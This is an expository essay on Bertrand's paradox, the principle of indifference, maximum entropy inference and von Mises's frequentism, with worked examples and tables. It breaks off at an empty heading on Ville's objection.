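It is not obvious why ignorance should let us predict how straws fall. Jaynes accepted that having no reason to prefer one event over another does not make them happen equally often, and that a precise machine could produce any distribution of chords on a given circle. But he argued that any distribution other than the one he derived would have to differ from one circle to the next. Someone without the skill to be certain of hitting a given circle surely could not produce one pattern on it and another a few inches away.

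He gave the same account of poker. The usual calculations treat every order of the pack as equally probable. If the hands depended on the order of the cards before the shuffle, we would say the cards had not been shuffled properly.

### The same symmetries with darts and sticks

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that symmetry under rotation and under changes of scale and position can give any of Bertrand's answers, depending on how the chord is selected.

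Suppose we push a dart through the middle of each straw, throw it at the circle, and turn the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If we shift the circle, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas in Jaynes's version the straw stays where it is and the midpoint changes. The probability that the dart lands in a small region must not depend on which circle we consider, so the midpoints are spread evenly over the area, q is 2, and the answer is 1/4.

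To get the answer 1/3, an experimenter can stand at the centre of the circle, spin a needle, walk to the circumference in the direction it points, spin it again and draw a line in the new direction. The circle's size doesn't matter because the method uses only angles, and we can put the circle anywhere before starting. Since the problem doesn't specify which way the experimenter faces for either spin, both angles must be uniformly distributed.

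Drory tested another version of this method. He drew a circle on a piece of paper and dropped it with a twist. He then twirled a pencil to choose a point on the circumference, stood a thin pointed stick upright there and let it fall. The stick fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of these chords (a share of 0.339) were longer than the triangle's side. A probability of 1/3 would give 121 such chords, and Jaynes's answer of 1/2 would give about 181.

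Drory concludes that Jaynes had the order backwards, because Jaynes's analysis was a mathematical description of tossing straws, so the experiment did not confirm it independently. He still thinks transformation groups are useful once we know the method for selecting chords, especially when it is unclear which quantity to treat as uniformly distributed.

Jaynes could reply that Drory's experimenters need to know where the circle is, while a person tossing straws does not. This difference explains why 1/2 is the right answer for lines that fall without regard to the circle. But Bertrand asked only about a random chord. Drory's examples show that thinking of straws adds information, although Jaynes said it would do "no violence to the problem".

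### Does the paradox stand?

Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, held that the original question is vague and can mean many different questions, each with its own consistent answer. He distinguished seven. *Bertrand's paradox, principle of indifference and frequencies* similarly treats all the solutions as valid once we specify the random experiment.

A frequentist will find this satisfactory, but van Fraassen saw that it gives up the principle of indifference. The principle was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem, and we do not need it if someone must first tell us which quantity is evenly spread.

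The philosopher Nicholas Shackel builds on this objection in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007). He argues that not knowing how somebody chose the chord is just more ignorance, which is what the principle should be able to handle. He also objects that Jaynes's solution answers a narrower question. Jaynes links the chords of different circles by supposing that one long line crosses them all, and nothing in Bertrand's question requires this.

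If we are indifferent between the methods themselves, the answer depends on how we count them. Averaging Bertrand's three answers gives 13/36, or about 0.361, but if we count Drory's needle and his falling stick as separate methods, the average is 17/48, or about 0.354. There are infinitely many methods, and Shackel argues that there are again many ways to spread probability evenly over them, so the paradox recurs when we choose among methods.

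Shackel also rejects the method that gives 1/4, because it puts the midpoints of all the diameters at a single point, so the diameters together have probability 0 although they cover the whole circle. This objection seems to apply to the other two methods as well, since they also give diameters probability 0. In one, a chord is a diameter only if its angle to the tangent is exactly 90 degrees, and in the other, only if its distance from the centre is exactly zero. Drory excludes diameters from the question, which leaves all three answers unchanged.

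In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Shackel concluded that the paradox refutes the general principle of indifference. He assumed that the principle is meant to solve every probability problem, a premise that a defender can drop. His 2024 book of the same title takes a similar route, proposing a more general principle about evidence that limits where indifference applies. He considers this solution in the spirit of Bertrand. He still disagrees with Jaynes, however, and titled the book's chapter on symmetry "The Forlorn Hope". In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Shackel and Rowbottom found that the maximum entropy principle, which some objective Bayesians prefer to indifference, does no better with Bertrand's chord problem.

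### What a strict version requires

Swanson reaches a similar conclusion from within logic. He defends his principle of indifference, the optional rule about swapping symbols, by noting that if we swapped + and × everywhere, only the notation of arithmetic would change.

If a point lies on the circumference of a circle, symmetry requires its probability to be spread evenly, because no point of the circumference differs from any other. For a point on a rod, symmetry requires only that the probabilities stay the same when we exchange the two ends. The middle of the rod differs from a point near one end, so nothing requires them to be equally probable.

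Bertrand's chord is more like the rod. In Swanson's version the premise describes a disc of unknown size and position, a triangle and a chord. Indifference requires only that the probabilities stay the same when we rotate the chord about the centre. Rotating a chord does not change its length, so indifference allows any probability from 0 to 1 that it is longer than the triangle's side. This supports Shackel's complaint about Jaynes, because Swanson's premise, like Jaynes's, leaves size and position open, but it contains no line that crosses two circles.

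Under Swanson's principle, oddly, defining a new quantity can restrict the probabilities of an old one. If we know only that a number c lies between 0 and 1, the principle places no restriction on its probabilities. If we then define d as 1 − c, the probabilities for c must be symmetrical about 1/2. If we instead define d so that it exchanges the range from 0 to 1/3 with the range from 1/3 to 1, c must be equally likely to fall below or above 1/3. Swanson explains that with two such numbers we can no longer tell which was the original, so the definition has changed the problem. Van Horn would disagree, since one of his four requirements is that defining a new symbol changes nothing.

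### Location and scale

Symmetry works better when the unknown quantity is a position or a size. Suppose a cable crosses under a very long straight road, and we have no idea where. Two surveyors measure distances from milestones b miles apart. If both know equally little, they must use the same density f, so f(x) = f(x + b) for every b. Only a constant density satisfies this, so equal lengths of road are equally probable.

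For an unknown size, the arbitrary choice is the unit of measurement. Suppose one person measures s in inches and another uses a unit that multiplies every reading by a. If they are equally ignorant of the size, they should use the same prior density f, which requires f(s) = a × f(as). This makes f(s) proportional to 1/s, so a size between 1 and 10 is as probable as one between 10 and 100. Jeffreys had already recommended this prior.

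The 1/s prior removes the conflict between length, area and volume. Suppose the factory's cubes have sides between 1/8 of a foot and 1 foot. The probability that the side is at most 1/2 foot is then log 4 / log 8 = 2/3. Starting from the area gives log 16 / log 64, and starting from the volume gives log 64 / log 512, which are also 2/3.

But the cubes in the original example could be as small as we like. As the lower limit approaches 0, the probability that a side is at most half a foot approaches 1. Once we know the limits, the problem also no longer looks the same at every scale, so it is not clear that symmetry still requires the 1/s prior.

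Neither prior adds up to 1 over an unlimited range, so neither is a probability distribution. Combining either one with data usually gives a posterior that is. If a measurement puts the cable at 10 miles, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.1 miles, the constant prior gives a normal posterior centred on 10 miles, with about 95 per cent of the probability between 9.8 and 10.2. Jaynes treats such priors as limits of priors that do add up to 1.

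Many problems are harder, and Jaynes conceded that he did not know how to apply his method to one of them, von Mises's example of water and wine. We know that a mixture is at least half wine and want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If we spread the probability evenly over the share of wine, the answer is 1/2. If we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, the answer is 1/3. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much open that no solution could satisfy all the symmetries.

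He also admitted that not every symmetry helps. Bertrand did not mention the brightness of the star Betelgeuse either, but we learn nothing from the fact that the answer cannot depend on it unless we had thought it might matter. So someone has to judge which omissions are relevant before calculating.

### Counting particles

Jaynes's best evidence for indifference came from physics. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density by treating certain cases as equally possible, without data on the positions and speeds of individual molecules. The prediction seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it. Jaynes called this an achievement of "pure thought".

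Twentieth-century physics complicated the story. Suppose two particles can each be in any of three states. There are three well-known ways to count the arrangements:

| Way of counting | Equally probable arrangements | Probability that both are in the same state | Particles that follow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maxwell–Boltzmann (which particle is where matters) | 9 | 3/9 = 1/3 | None exactly |
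| Bose–Einstein (only the number in each state matters) | 6 | 3/6 = 1/2 | Photons |
| Fermi–Dirac (as Bose–Einstein, but no two can share a state) | 3 | 0 | Electrons |

Each of the three gives the same probabilities after we relabel the particles or the states, so we cannot use symmetry to choose between them. If we treat particles as individuals and their states as kinds, the first two are the measures Carnap compared. Maxwell–Boltzmann counting gives equal weight to every state-description, and Bose–Einstein counting is m*.

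Maxwell's predictions remained accurate because the three counts nearly agree when there are far more states than particles. With two particles and 1,000 states, the probability that they share one is 0.001, about 0.002 or 0, depending on the count.

A defender of indifference can answer that quantum theory explains the difference. Exchanging two photons does not produce a new state, so two photons have only six possible states, and two electrons have three. Given that theory, equal probabilities for these states look as reasonable as equal probabilities for the faces of a die. Jaynes could accept this, because he thought a problem should mention every circumstance that might affect the result.

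The reply defends indifference as a rule for reasoning from a premise, but it does not show that thought alone can identify the equally probable cases, since physicists accept quantum theory because of experiments.

### Can ignorance yield a number?

In the University of Pittsburgh course *HPS 0628 Paradox*, the philosopher John Norton starts with a coin toss. The mechanics of a toss are the same for both faces, which is a good basis for equal probabilities and also gives us no reason to favour one face. The principle of indifference assigns equal probabilities whenever we have no reason to favour one outcome, even where we know of no such mechanism. Norton thinks that relying on the lack of a reason alone leads to the paradoxes.

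Terrence Fine argued in *Theories of Probability* (1973) that someone who is truly ignorant about a list of alternatives is just as ignorant about the lists we get by combining or dividing them, but that indifference gives different probabilities for each list. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), Norton concluded that probabilities cannot represent complete ignorance. If we know only that a ball is red, white or blue, he would give "red", "blue" and "red or blue" the same degree of support. But if "red" and "blue" each have probability p, then "red or blue" has probability 2p, which equals p only if p is 0. By the same argument white would also have probability 0, although the ball must be one of the three colours.

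Norton therefore gives up additivity and keeps indifference. Van Horn's requirement on strict implication rules this out. Defenders of probability can add that someone who knows there are exactly three possible colours is not completely ignorant. This is a good answer for the ball and the three boxes, but it helps less with the cubes, where we know the range of the sides but have no list of basic cases.

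Other critics would represent ignorance by a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1. This avoids choosing between length and volume, but it can make learning impossible. Suppose Laplace's urn holds either two white balls or one of each colour, and two draws are both white. These draws raise a prior of 0.01 for two white balls to about 0.04, and a prior of 0.99 to about 0.997. But if we allow every prior between 0 and 1, every posterior between 0 and 1 remains possible however many white balls we draw.

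## Maximum entropy: probabilities from partial information

We can assign probabilities by symmetry when our information is the same for every case. Often, though, we know something that favours some cases but doesn't determine how probable each one is. Suppose somebody has thrown a die a great many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5 spots, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions have this average. The die could land on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half, or it could show a 1 in 30 per cent of throws and a 6 in the other 70 per cent. Both distributions give a 2 zero probability, but it would be strange to conclude from an average of 4.5 that a 2 is impossible.

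For such problems, Jaynes proposed in 1957 that we choose the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that agree with the information. Entropy is minus the sum of p log p over the outcomes, and it measures how spread out a distribution is. With natural logarithms, it is 0 if one outcome is certain, 0.61 for the die that shows only 1s and 6s, 0.69 for the one that shows only 4s and 5s, and 1.79 for a fair die, the maximum for six sides. *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an essay from the Santa Fe Institute's press, gives the motive for the rule: equal probabilities are the least prejudiced choice in total ignorance, and in partial ignorance we should use all the information we have and nothing else.

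The rule needs "testable" information. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, calls information testable if, for any proposed distribution, we can determine whether the distribution agrees with it. "The average is 4.5" is testable. If we hear only that Jones was pleased by the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100, we have learned something, but no distribution clearly agrees or disagrees with it.

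### The die that averages 4.5

We can find the distribution with the greatest entropy by asking what happens if we disturb it slightly. Take a tiny probability 2ε away from a 3, and give ε each to a 2 and a 4. The total and the average stay the same, so the new distribution is also permitted. If the entropy was already at its maximum, so small a change must leave it almost exactly as it was. Adding ε to a probability p changes −p log p by about −ε(log p + 1), so the gains and losses cancel only if

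2 log p₃ = log p₂ + log p₄.

This means that p₄/p₃ = p₃/p₂. The same argument works for any three neighbouring faces, so each probability is the previous one multiplied by a constant factor x:

p_k = x^k / (x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶).

The average determines x. The average is 3.5 if x is 1, about 4.42 if x is 1.4, and about 4.58 if x is 1.5. An average of 4.5 requires x to be about 1.449, which gives the first row of probabilities below.

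| Rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |

If we know nothing about the average, we can move probability from any face to any other, and the same reasoning makes all six probabilities equal. The principle of indifference is therefore the special case of the maximum entropy rule with no constraint.

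*Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) traces the method to statistical mechanics, which describes huge numbers of particles by a few large-scale quantities. If we replace the faces of the die with the possible energies of a system and fix the average energy, the rule gives the Boltzmann distribution, which has the same exponential form, with x depending on the temperature.

The second row of the table shows why the rule needs to be justified. The sum of the squared probabilities also measures how concentrated a distribution is, and minimizing it also gives equal probabilities when there is no constraint. But when the average must be 5, minimizing it gives both a 1 and a 2 a probability of exactly 0, while maximum entropy gives a 1 a probability of about 0.02. This is a reason to prefer entropy to the sum of squares, but it doesn't rule out other measures.

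### Counting sequences

Jaynes's main argument in *Prior Probabilities* is based on counting the orders in which a set of results can occur. Suppose ten throws of a die average 4.5. They could be five 4s and five 5s, which can occur in 252 orders, or three 1s and seven 6s, which can occur in 120. One 1, one 3, two 4s, three 5s and three 6s also average 4.5, and they can occur in 50,400 orders.

Jaynes showed that, when there are many throws, the set of frequencies with the greatest entropy can come about in more ways than any other set that agrees with the average. The ratio between the two numbers of ways grows exponentially with the number of throws. In 1,000 throws, the frequencies in the first row of the table can come about in tens of millions of times as many ways as those in the second.

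He did not think this proves that an experiment will produce these frequencies. If Mr A knows two averages and Mr B knows a third as well, they will generally predict different distributions, and they cannot both be right. The maximum entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most probable result only if the information includes every constraint that operates in the experiment.

The argument also treats every sequence of throws as equally probable, which assumes a fair die. Strictly, the count gives the frequencies to expect if a fair die happened to average 4.5 over a long run. But over 1,000 throws, that would be more than 18 standard deviations from a fair die's expected average, so anyone would conclude that the die was loaded. They would then have to ask what kinds of loading are likely, which cannot be determined from the count.

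Carnap rejected equal weights for sequences because they prevent learning, but Jaynes saw the lack of connection between trials as a virtue. If we know only that n trials should produce np successes on average, the maximum entropy rule gives each sequence with r successes the probability p^r(1 − p)^(n−r), the standard formula for independent trials. The trials come out independent because we had no information about a connection, and Jaynes thought assuming one would be arbitrary.

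### Shore and Johnson's axioms

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson justified the rule without counting sequences. They required a method of choosing a distribution to give consistent results when we can solve the same problem in more than one way. The method must give a single answer, and that answer must not depend on the coordinates we use. If we have separate information about two independent systems, we must get the same result whether we treat them separately or together. We must also get the same result whether we treat a subset of the outcomes on its own or as part of the whole. They proved that any method that meets these requirements, and works by maximising some quantity, must give the same results as maximising entropy.

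The requirement about separate systems excludes many alternatives to maximising entropy, including minimising the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose that each of two bent coins has a probability of 0.7 of landing heads, and that we know nothing else. Treating the coins separately gives two heads a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and maximising the entropy of the four joint outcomes gives the same number. Minimising the sum of squares gives 0.45. Learning that the first coin landed heads would then lower the probability of heads for the second from 0.7 to about 0.64, although we have no information that connects them.

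Shore and Johnson proved their result for a more general rule, which starts from a prior distribution q and chooses the permitted distribution p with the smallest sum of p log(p/q), a measure of how far p departs from q. If q is uniform, this is the same as maximising entropy. In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) derives the general rule from similar demands: one method should serve every problem, beliefs should change only as far as new information requires, and independent systems should remain independent until we learn otherwise. He treats entropy as a tool that needs no interpretation as heat, disorder or an amount of information. His later review, *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities* (2021), presents both Jaynes's rule and Bayes' rule as special cases of the general rule.

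The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink argues in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1997) that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or assume too much, and that a wider family of rules, based on the Rényi entropies, meets the reasonable part of the requirements. One such rule minimises the sum of the squared probabilities. It treats the two coins correctly if we add the information that they are independent, and it differs from maximum entropy only if we know nothing about a connection between them. The proof therefore depends on treating a lack of information about a connection as information that there is none. That is a sensible default, and science would be hard without it, but someone who departs from it does not contradict themselves.

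### Wolf's dice

In the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf threw a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. Jaynes used these records to demonstrate the method. *Wolf's Dice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the data. The table gives the results for the more uneven die. A fair die would show each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of about 53.

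| Face | Throws observed | Maximum entropy with two constraints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,287 |
| 2 | 3,449 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 2,824 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 2,914 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,851 |

With no constraint, maximum entropy predicts a fair die. Chi-squared is then about 271, whereas a fair die would usually give less than 11. Jaynes asked what could be physically wrong with the die. Makers hollow out the spots, so the 6 face loses the most material and the opposite face, the 1, loses the least. This shifts the centre of gravity towards the 1 and makes high numbers more frequent. A die that is slightly too long between the 3 and the 4 lands on those faces less often. He therefore used two constraints, the average number of spots and the combined frequency of 3s and 4s. Chi-squared drops to about 9.4 with these constraints, as the third column shows.

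That is still slightly too high, since chance alone would produce a value that large about one time in 40. The die showed 2, 3 and 6 more often than the fitted distribution predicts. These three faces meet at one corner, so a small chip there would explain the difference.

Most of the credit for this success belongs to Jaynes's ideas about what makes dice unfair, because the two constraints came from them and not from the rule. A statistician who assumed the same exponential form and chose its parameters to make the data as probable as possible would have obtained exactly the same numbers. The example does support Jaynes's advice to treat a persistent misfit as a sign of a missing constraint. He thought the rule was most useful when it fails, and his best example was the heat capacity of materials. By 1900 physicists knew that Gibbs's methods, which amount to maximum entropy, gave wrong values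 for it. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, one of the founding ideas of quantum theory.

### Friedman and Shimony's objection

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that the rule conflicts with the ordinary laws of probability. A die with three faces, marked 1, 2 and 3, is enough to show the problem. Before we know anything about its average, the rule gives a 2 a probability of 1/3. It gives the following values once we learn the average:

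| Average | Probability of a 2 |
| --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 0.147 |
| 1.5 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.333 |
| 2.5 | 0.268 |
| 2.8 | 0.147 |

Learning the average can lower the probability of a 2 but can never raise it. By the laws of probability, our present probability of a 2 must equal the average of the values it might take once we learn the die's average, weighted by how probable each value is. None of these values is above 1/3, so their weighted average can equal 1/3 only if we are certain that the die averages 2. An assignment meant to express ignorance about the die therefore commits us to certainty about its average. Friedman (1973) points out in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes* that, in physics, the same argument would require someone who knows only a system's possible energies to be certain that its surroundings were infinitely hot.

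Tribus and Motroni, in *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, saw no inconsistency. They argued that "the average is 2" and "I have no reason to prefer one face" express the same thing because they lead to the same distribution. Friedman replied that this argument takes the rule for granted. Someone who has measured the average as 2 has positive information that someone who knows only that the die has three faces lacks.

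Two other defenders, Gage and Hestenes, noted that equal probabilities already imply an expected value of 2. Friedman agreed but thought it a mistake to be certain of a provisional estimate, because no evidence could then change it. He also rejected the argument that the average of a long run of throws would almost certainly approach 2. This would be true if the die were fair and the throws independent, but when we know nothing about a die, a long run of 3s should make us expect more 3s, so we cannot treat the throws as independent. In *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities* (1973), Shimony rejected a further defence by Hobson and extended the criticism.

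Caticha attributes the paradox to confusing two kinds of ignorance. If we know neither which quantity matters nor its value, we have no constraint, and equal probabilities are correct. If we know that the average is the relevant quantity but not what it is, we should use the exponential formula with x unknown and assign probabilities to the possible values of x. Someone who thinks averages of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 are equally probable would assign a probability of about 0.29 to the outcome 2, and learning the average could raise or lower that probability.

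This works for people in the second position. It helps less if someone starts in the first and then happens to learn the average, because their probability of a 2 still falls whatever average they learn, unless it is exactly 2. A defender can reply that "the average is 1.5" describes a distribution, not an event that could have had a probability beforehand, so the law about weighted averages does not apply. But then maximising entropy is a different operation from updating on data, and Jaynes's rules for consistent reasoning do not obviously cover it.

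### Judy Benjamin

Bas van Fraassen illustrated a related difficulty with a story based on the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin is lost during an exercise. Her map shows Red and Blue territory, each divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its Headquarters Company area.

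The message seems to have no bearing on whether she is in Red or Blue. But if she changes her probabilities as little as possible, by minimising relative entropy, this is the result:

| | Headquarters area | Second company area | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, before | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Blue, before | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Red, after | 0.351 | 0.117 | 0.467 |
| Blue, after | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.533 |

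Moving from even odds to 3 to 1 within Red adds relative entropy in proportion to the probability of being in Red, so making Red a little less probable reduces the total. The probability of Blue would also rise to 0.533 if the message gave odds of 1 to 3, and any odds except even ones raise it. As in Friedman and Shimony's problem, if Judy knew that such a message was coming, she could predict that Blue would become more probable, so it is hard to see why she should wait for the message.

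Lukits, in *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports the rule. The limiting case counts in its favour. If the message told Judy that she was certainly not in Red's second company area, three equally probable areas would remain, two of them Blue, and everybody would accept that the probability of Blue rises to 2/3. A message that makes that area less probable without excluding it could reasonably raise the probability of Blue by a smaller amount.

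Counting gives another reason. If 1,000 soldiers are dropped at random into the four areas, and three-quarters of those in Red land in its headquarters area, then most likely about 533 are in Blue, because an uneven split is less improbable when fewer soldiers are in Red. So 0.533 is right if the odds in the message reflect this kind of coincidence. If they reflect something unrelated to the number of soldiers in Red, such as a road that leads towards Red headquarters, the probability of Blue should stay at 0.5. Judy doesn't know which is the case, but the rule gives 0.533 either way.

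### From averages to constraints

People observe the average of a sample, but the rule needs a constraint on a probability distribution. Jaynes's die had been thrown many times, so the observed average would be close to the long-run average. *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* (1996), also by Uffink, argues that Jaynes's justification for equating the sample average with the distribution's expected value is unsatisfactory, and shows that other ways of turning data into constraints can lead to very different probabilities.

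Equating a sample's average with the expected value can be a serious mistake when the sample is small. If we throw a die twice and get a 3 and a 6, the average is 4.5, and maximum entropy then gives a probability of 0.347 for a 6 on the next throw, the same as if 20,000 throws had averaged 4.5. Yet a fair die averages 4.5 or more in 10 of the 36 possible pairs of throws. If we throw the die once and get a 6, the average is 6, and the same method makes another 6 certain.

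Caticha accepts the criticism but thinks it applies to a misuse of the method, in which a sample average is treated as an expected value. He would keep the exponential formula but use the sample as data to estimate its unknown parameter by Bayes' theorem. The estimate then lies between the observed average and what the prior suggests, and gets closer to the observed average as the sample grows.

He also warns that anyone who can average some data can also average their squares and cubes. If we don't know which of these averages matters, we have no constraint to impose, and the method "gives no answer at all". The correction is sound, but it narrows the method considerably. We need to know which quantities are relevant, as Jaynes did for Wolf's dice, and we need a prior for the parameter. Choosing a prior is the kind of problem that maximum entropy was supposed to solve.

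### Continuous quantities

The cube factory problem also affects this rule. When a quantity can take any value in a range, the distribution with the greatest entropy depends on how we describe the quantity, so using length or volume again gives different answers. Jaynes acknowledged this in 1968 and proposed using transformation groups to find the right starting distribution, then maximising entropy relative to it.

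This solution depends on a symmetry argument, which is disputed for Bertrand's chord. Shackel and Rowbottom show that maximizing entropy cannot replace that argument, because the set of chords has no natural measure of its own. We have to borrow one from another quantity, such as an angle or a distance, and a suitable choice can give any probability from 0 to 1 that the chord is longer than the triangle's side. Shackel and Rowbottom also describe a new "revenge paradox" of the chords, which arises only for maximum entropy.

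Comparing the entropies of the competing answers does not help, because these entropies depend on the units of measurement. A uniform distribution over a range of length L has entropy log L, which changes if we measure an angle in radians instead of degrees.

According to Shackel and Rowbottom, the philosopher Jon Williamson is untroubled by cases in which the maximum entropy rule gives no unique answer. They doubt that an objective Bayesian can accept such cases, since Jaynes introduced the rule so that everyone with the same information would assign the same probabilities.

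### Williamson's three norms

Williamson has developed the most systematic present-day version of objective Bayesianism. It has three norms:

- **Probability:** a person's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.
- **Calibration:** they should fit the person's evidence, including what it reveals about physical probabilities.
- **Equivocation:** beyond that, they should be close enough to equal probabilities for the basic outcomes.

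If the evidence shows only that a patient's chance of recovery is between 0.6 and 0.8, calibration keeps the degree of belief within that range, and equivocation favours 0.6, the value nearest 1/2. The words "close enough" leave room for some disagreement, so Williamson does not promise a unique answer to every problem.

Calibration also offers a reply to Carnap's complaint about learning. Suppose 80 of 100 ravens are black. A standard statistical method gives a range of about 0.72 to 0.88 for the physical probability that a raven is black, and the ranges it gives contain the true probability in about 95 per cent of such samples. Someone who accepts this range should believe to degree 0.72 that the next raven will be black. Learning happens through calibration, and equivocation only chooses a point in the range.

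Williamson also does not require people to revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Instead, they apply the norms afresh to all their evidence, which usually gives the same result. Where the results differ, as in Friedman and Shimony's example, he follows the norms. He therefore answers their objection by giving up the law it relies on, at least as a constraint on how beliefs change over time.

Jon Williamson's *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?* (2024) reviews how this approach extends to languages with words such as "every" and "some". Such languages can describe infinitely many individuals, and there may be no single probability function with the greatest entropy. Williamson instead uses functions with maximal entropy, meaning that no other permitted function has greater entropy. He argues that the resulting logic overcomes some problems of Carnap's approach and of subjectivism.

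The theory still leaves choices to the user. If we want a range that is right in 99 per cent of samples instead of 95, the degree of belief about the next raven falls from 0.72 to 0.70, and we have to decide how much reliability is enough. Equivocation also needs a list of basic outcomes, so the probability that a ball is white can depend on how many colours we distinguish. Calibration assumes that there are physical probabilities to calibrate to, and for a frequentist these are the only probabilities.

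## Long-run frequency: collectives, reference classes and single cases

Frequentism is attractive because it lets us find a probability by counting. The mathematician John Kerrich tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads, and the statistician Karl Pearson got 12,012 heads in 24,000 tosses. Neither result depends on what Kerrich or Pearson knew beforehand, and anyone can repeat the experiment. But most coins are tossed only a few times, so it is hard to say which tosses to count.

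### Counting actual trials

According to finite frequentism, the probability of an outcome is its share of the trials that actually take place. This works well for populations. If 212 of a school's 1,000 pupils wear glasses, the frequency is 0.212, and we don't have to imagine any further pupils.

Finite frequentism, which equates a probability with the share of actual outcomes, works badly for coins. If somebody tosses a new coin once and then melts it down, the share of heads is 0 or 1, so on this view the coin was not fair. A coin tossed 3 times or 10,001 times cannot be fair either, because half of an odd number is not a whole number. Pruss (2012) adds in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments* that finite frequencies are always ratios of whole numbers, while quantum physics also allows irrational probabilities.

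Independence is also a problem if probabilities are frequencies in a finite record. Suppose that on each of 101 days we record whether a coin lands heads and whether it rains. If there are a days with heads, b days with rain and c days with both, independence requires c/101 = a/101 × b/101, or 101 × c = a × b. Since 101 is prime, it must divide a or b, so one of them must be 0 or 101. The coin and the weather are therefore dependent unless one of them came out the same way every day.

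A finite frequentist can reply that we call a coin fair if its share of heads is close to 1/2. That covers Kerrich's coin but not the melted one. *"Mises redux" — Redux* (Hájek 1996) gives fifteen arguments against finite frequentism. Many frequentists avoid its main problems by defining probability as the frequency an outcome would have if the trials went on forever.

### Von Mises's collectives

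Von Mises gave this idea a mathematical form in 1919. As Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, explain, he thought that probability theory should study random sequences as geometry studies lines and planes. He made the sequences infinite to keep the theory simple, just as Euclid's lines have no ends. He called such a sequence a collective, and it has to meet two conditions:

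- The share of each outcome approaches a limit as the number of trials grows.
- The limit stays the same if we keep only some of the trials, provided that we choose them by a rule that does not use the result of the trial in question. The rule may use the trial's number and all the earlier results.

The probability of an outcome is the limit of its share of the trials. A sequence that alternates heads and tails for ever meets the condition on limits, since the share of heads approaches 1/2. But it fails the condition on rules, because a rule that keeps only the odd-numbered tosses selects nothing but heads, and a gambler who bet on heads at only those tosses would always win. Von Mises saw the condition on rules as a law of nature, familiar from casinos, that no gambling system works.

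The multiplication rule for independent tosses follows from the two conditions. Suppose the limiting share of heads is 0.6. One permitted selection rule keeps only the tosses that come straight after a head, and heads must make up 0.6 of those too. The share of tosses that are heads and followed by another head is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In one of von Mises's examples, we cut a collective into groups of three and replace each group with its majority result. With the same 0.6 share, heads is the majority in 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648 of the groups.

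### Which rules must a collective survive?

Taken literally, the condition on rules is impossible to meet. A selection rule is a function that takes the results so far and returns "keep the next toss" or "skip it". For any particular sequence, some function happens to return "keep" exactly when the next toss is a head, so it selects only heads even though that toss is not among its inputs.

Von Mises's followers therefore had to limit the rules. Arthur Copeland, Reichenbach and Popper allowed only rules that keep the tosses that follow a given pattern, such as head-tail-head. Von Mises rejected this proposal because it is easy to construct sequences whose limiting frequencies stay the same under all of these rules, and he did not think a sequence could be random if someone could predict it.

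Abraham Wald found a solution that satisfied von Mises. He pointed out that any logical system can express only countably many rules, meaning we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. He proved that for every such list there are sequences whose long-run frequencies stay the same under all the rules on it.

His construction is easiest to follow with two rules, "keep every toss" and "keep each toss that follows a head". For each new toss, we note which rules would keep it and count the earlier tosses kept by exactly the same rules. We write heads if the count is even and tails if it is odd.

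| Toss | Rules that keep it | Earlier tosses with the same set of rules | Result | Share of heads so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every toss | 0 | Heads | 1 |
| 2 | Both | 0 | Heads | 1 |
| 3 | Both | 1 | Tails | 2/3 |
| 4 | Every toss | 1 | Tails | 1/2 |
| 5 | Every toss | 2 | Heads | 3/5 |
| 6 | Both | 2 | Heads | 2/3 |
| 7 | Both | 3 | Tails | 4/7 |
| 8 | Every toss | 3 | Tails | 1/2 |

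The pattern of two heads and two tails repeats forever. Half of all the tosses are heads, and so are half of the tosses that follow a head. The pattern doesn't look random only because the list of rules is so short. The rule "keep each toss that follows two tails" would pick out only heads, and if we add it to the list, the construction gives a different sequence. For an infinite list, Wald added the rules one at a time at long intervals.

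In 1940, the logician Alonzo Church proposed the natural choice of admitting every selection rule that a computer could follow. With these rules, collectives exist, but no program can write one out.

### Ville's objection

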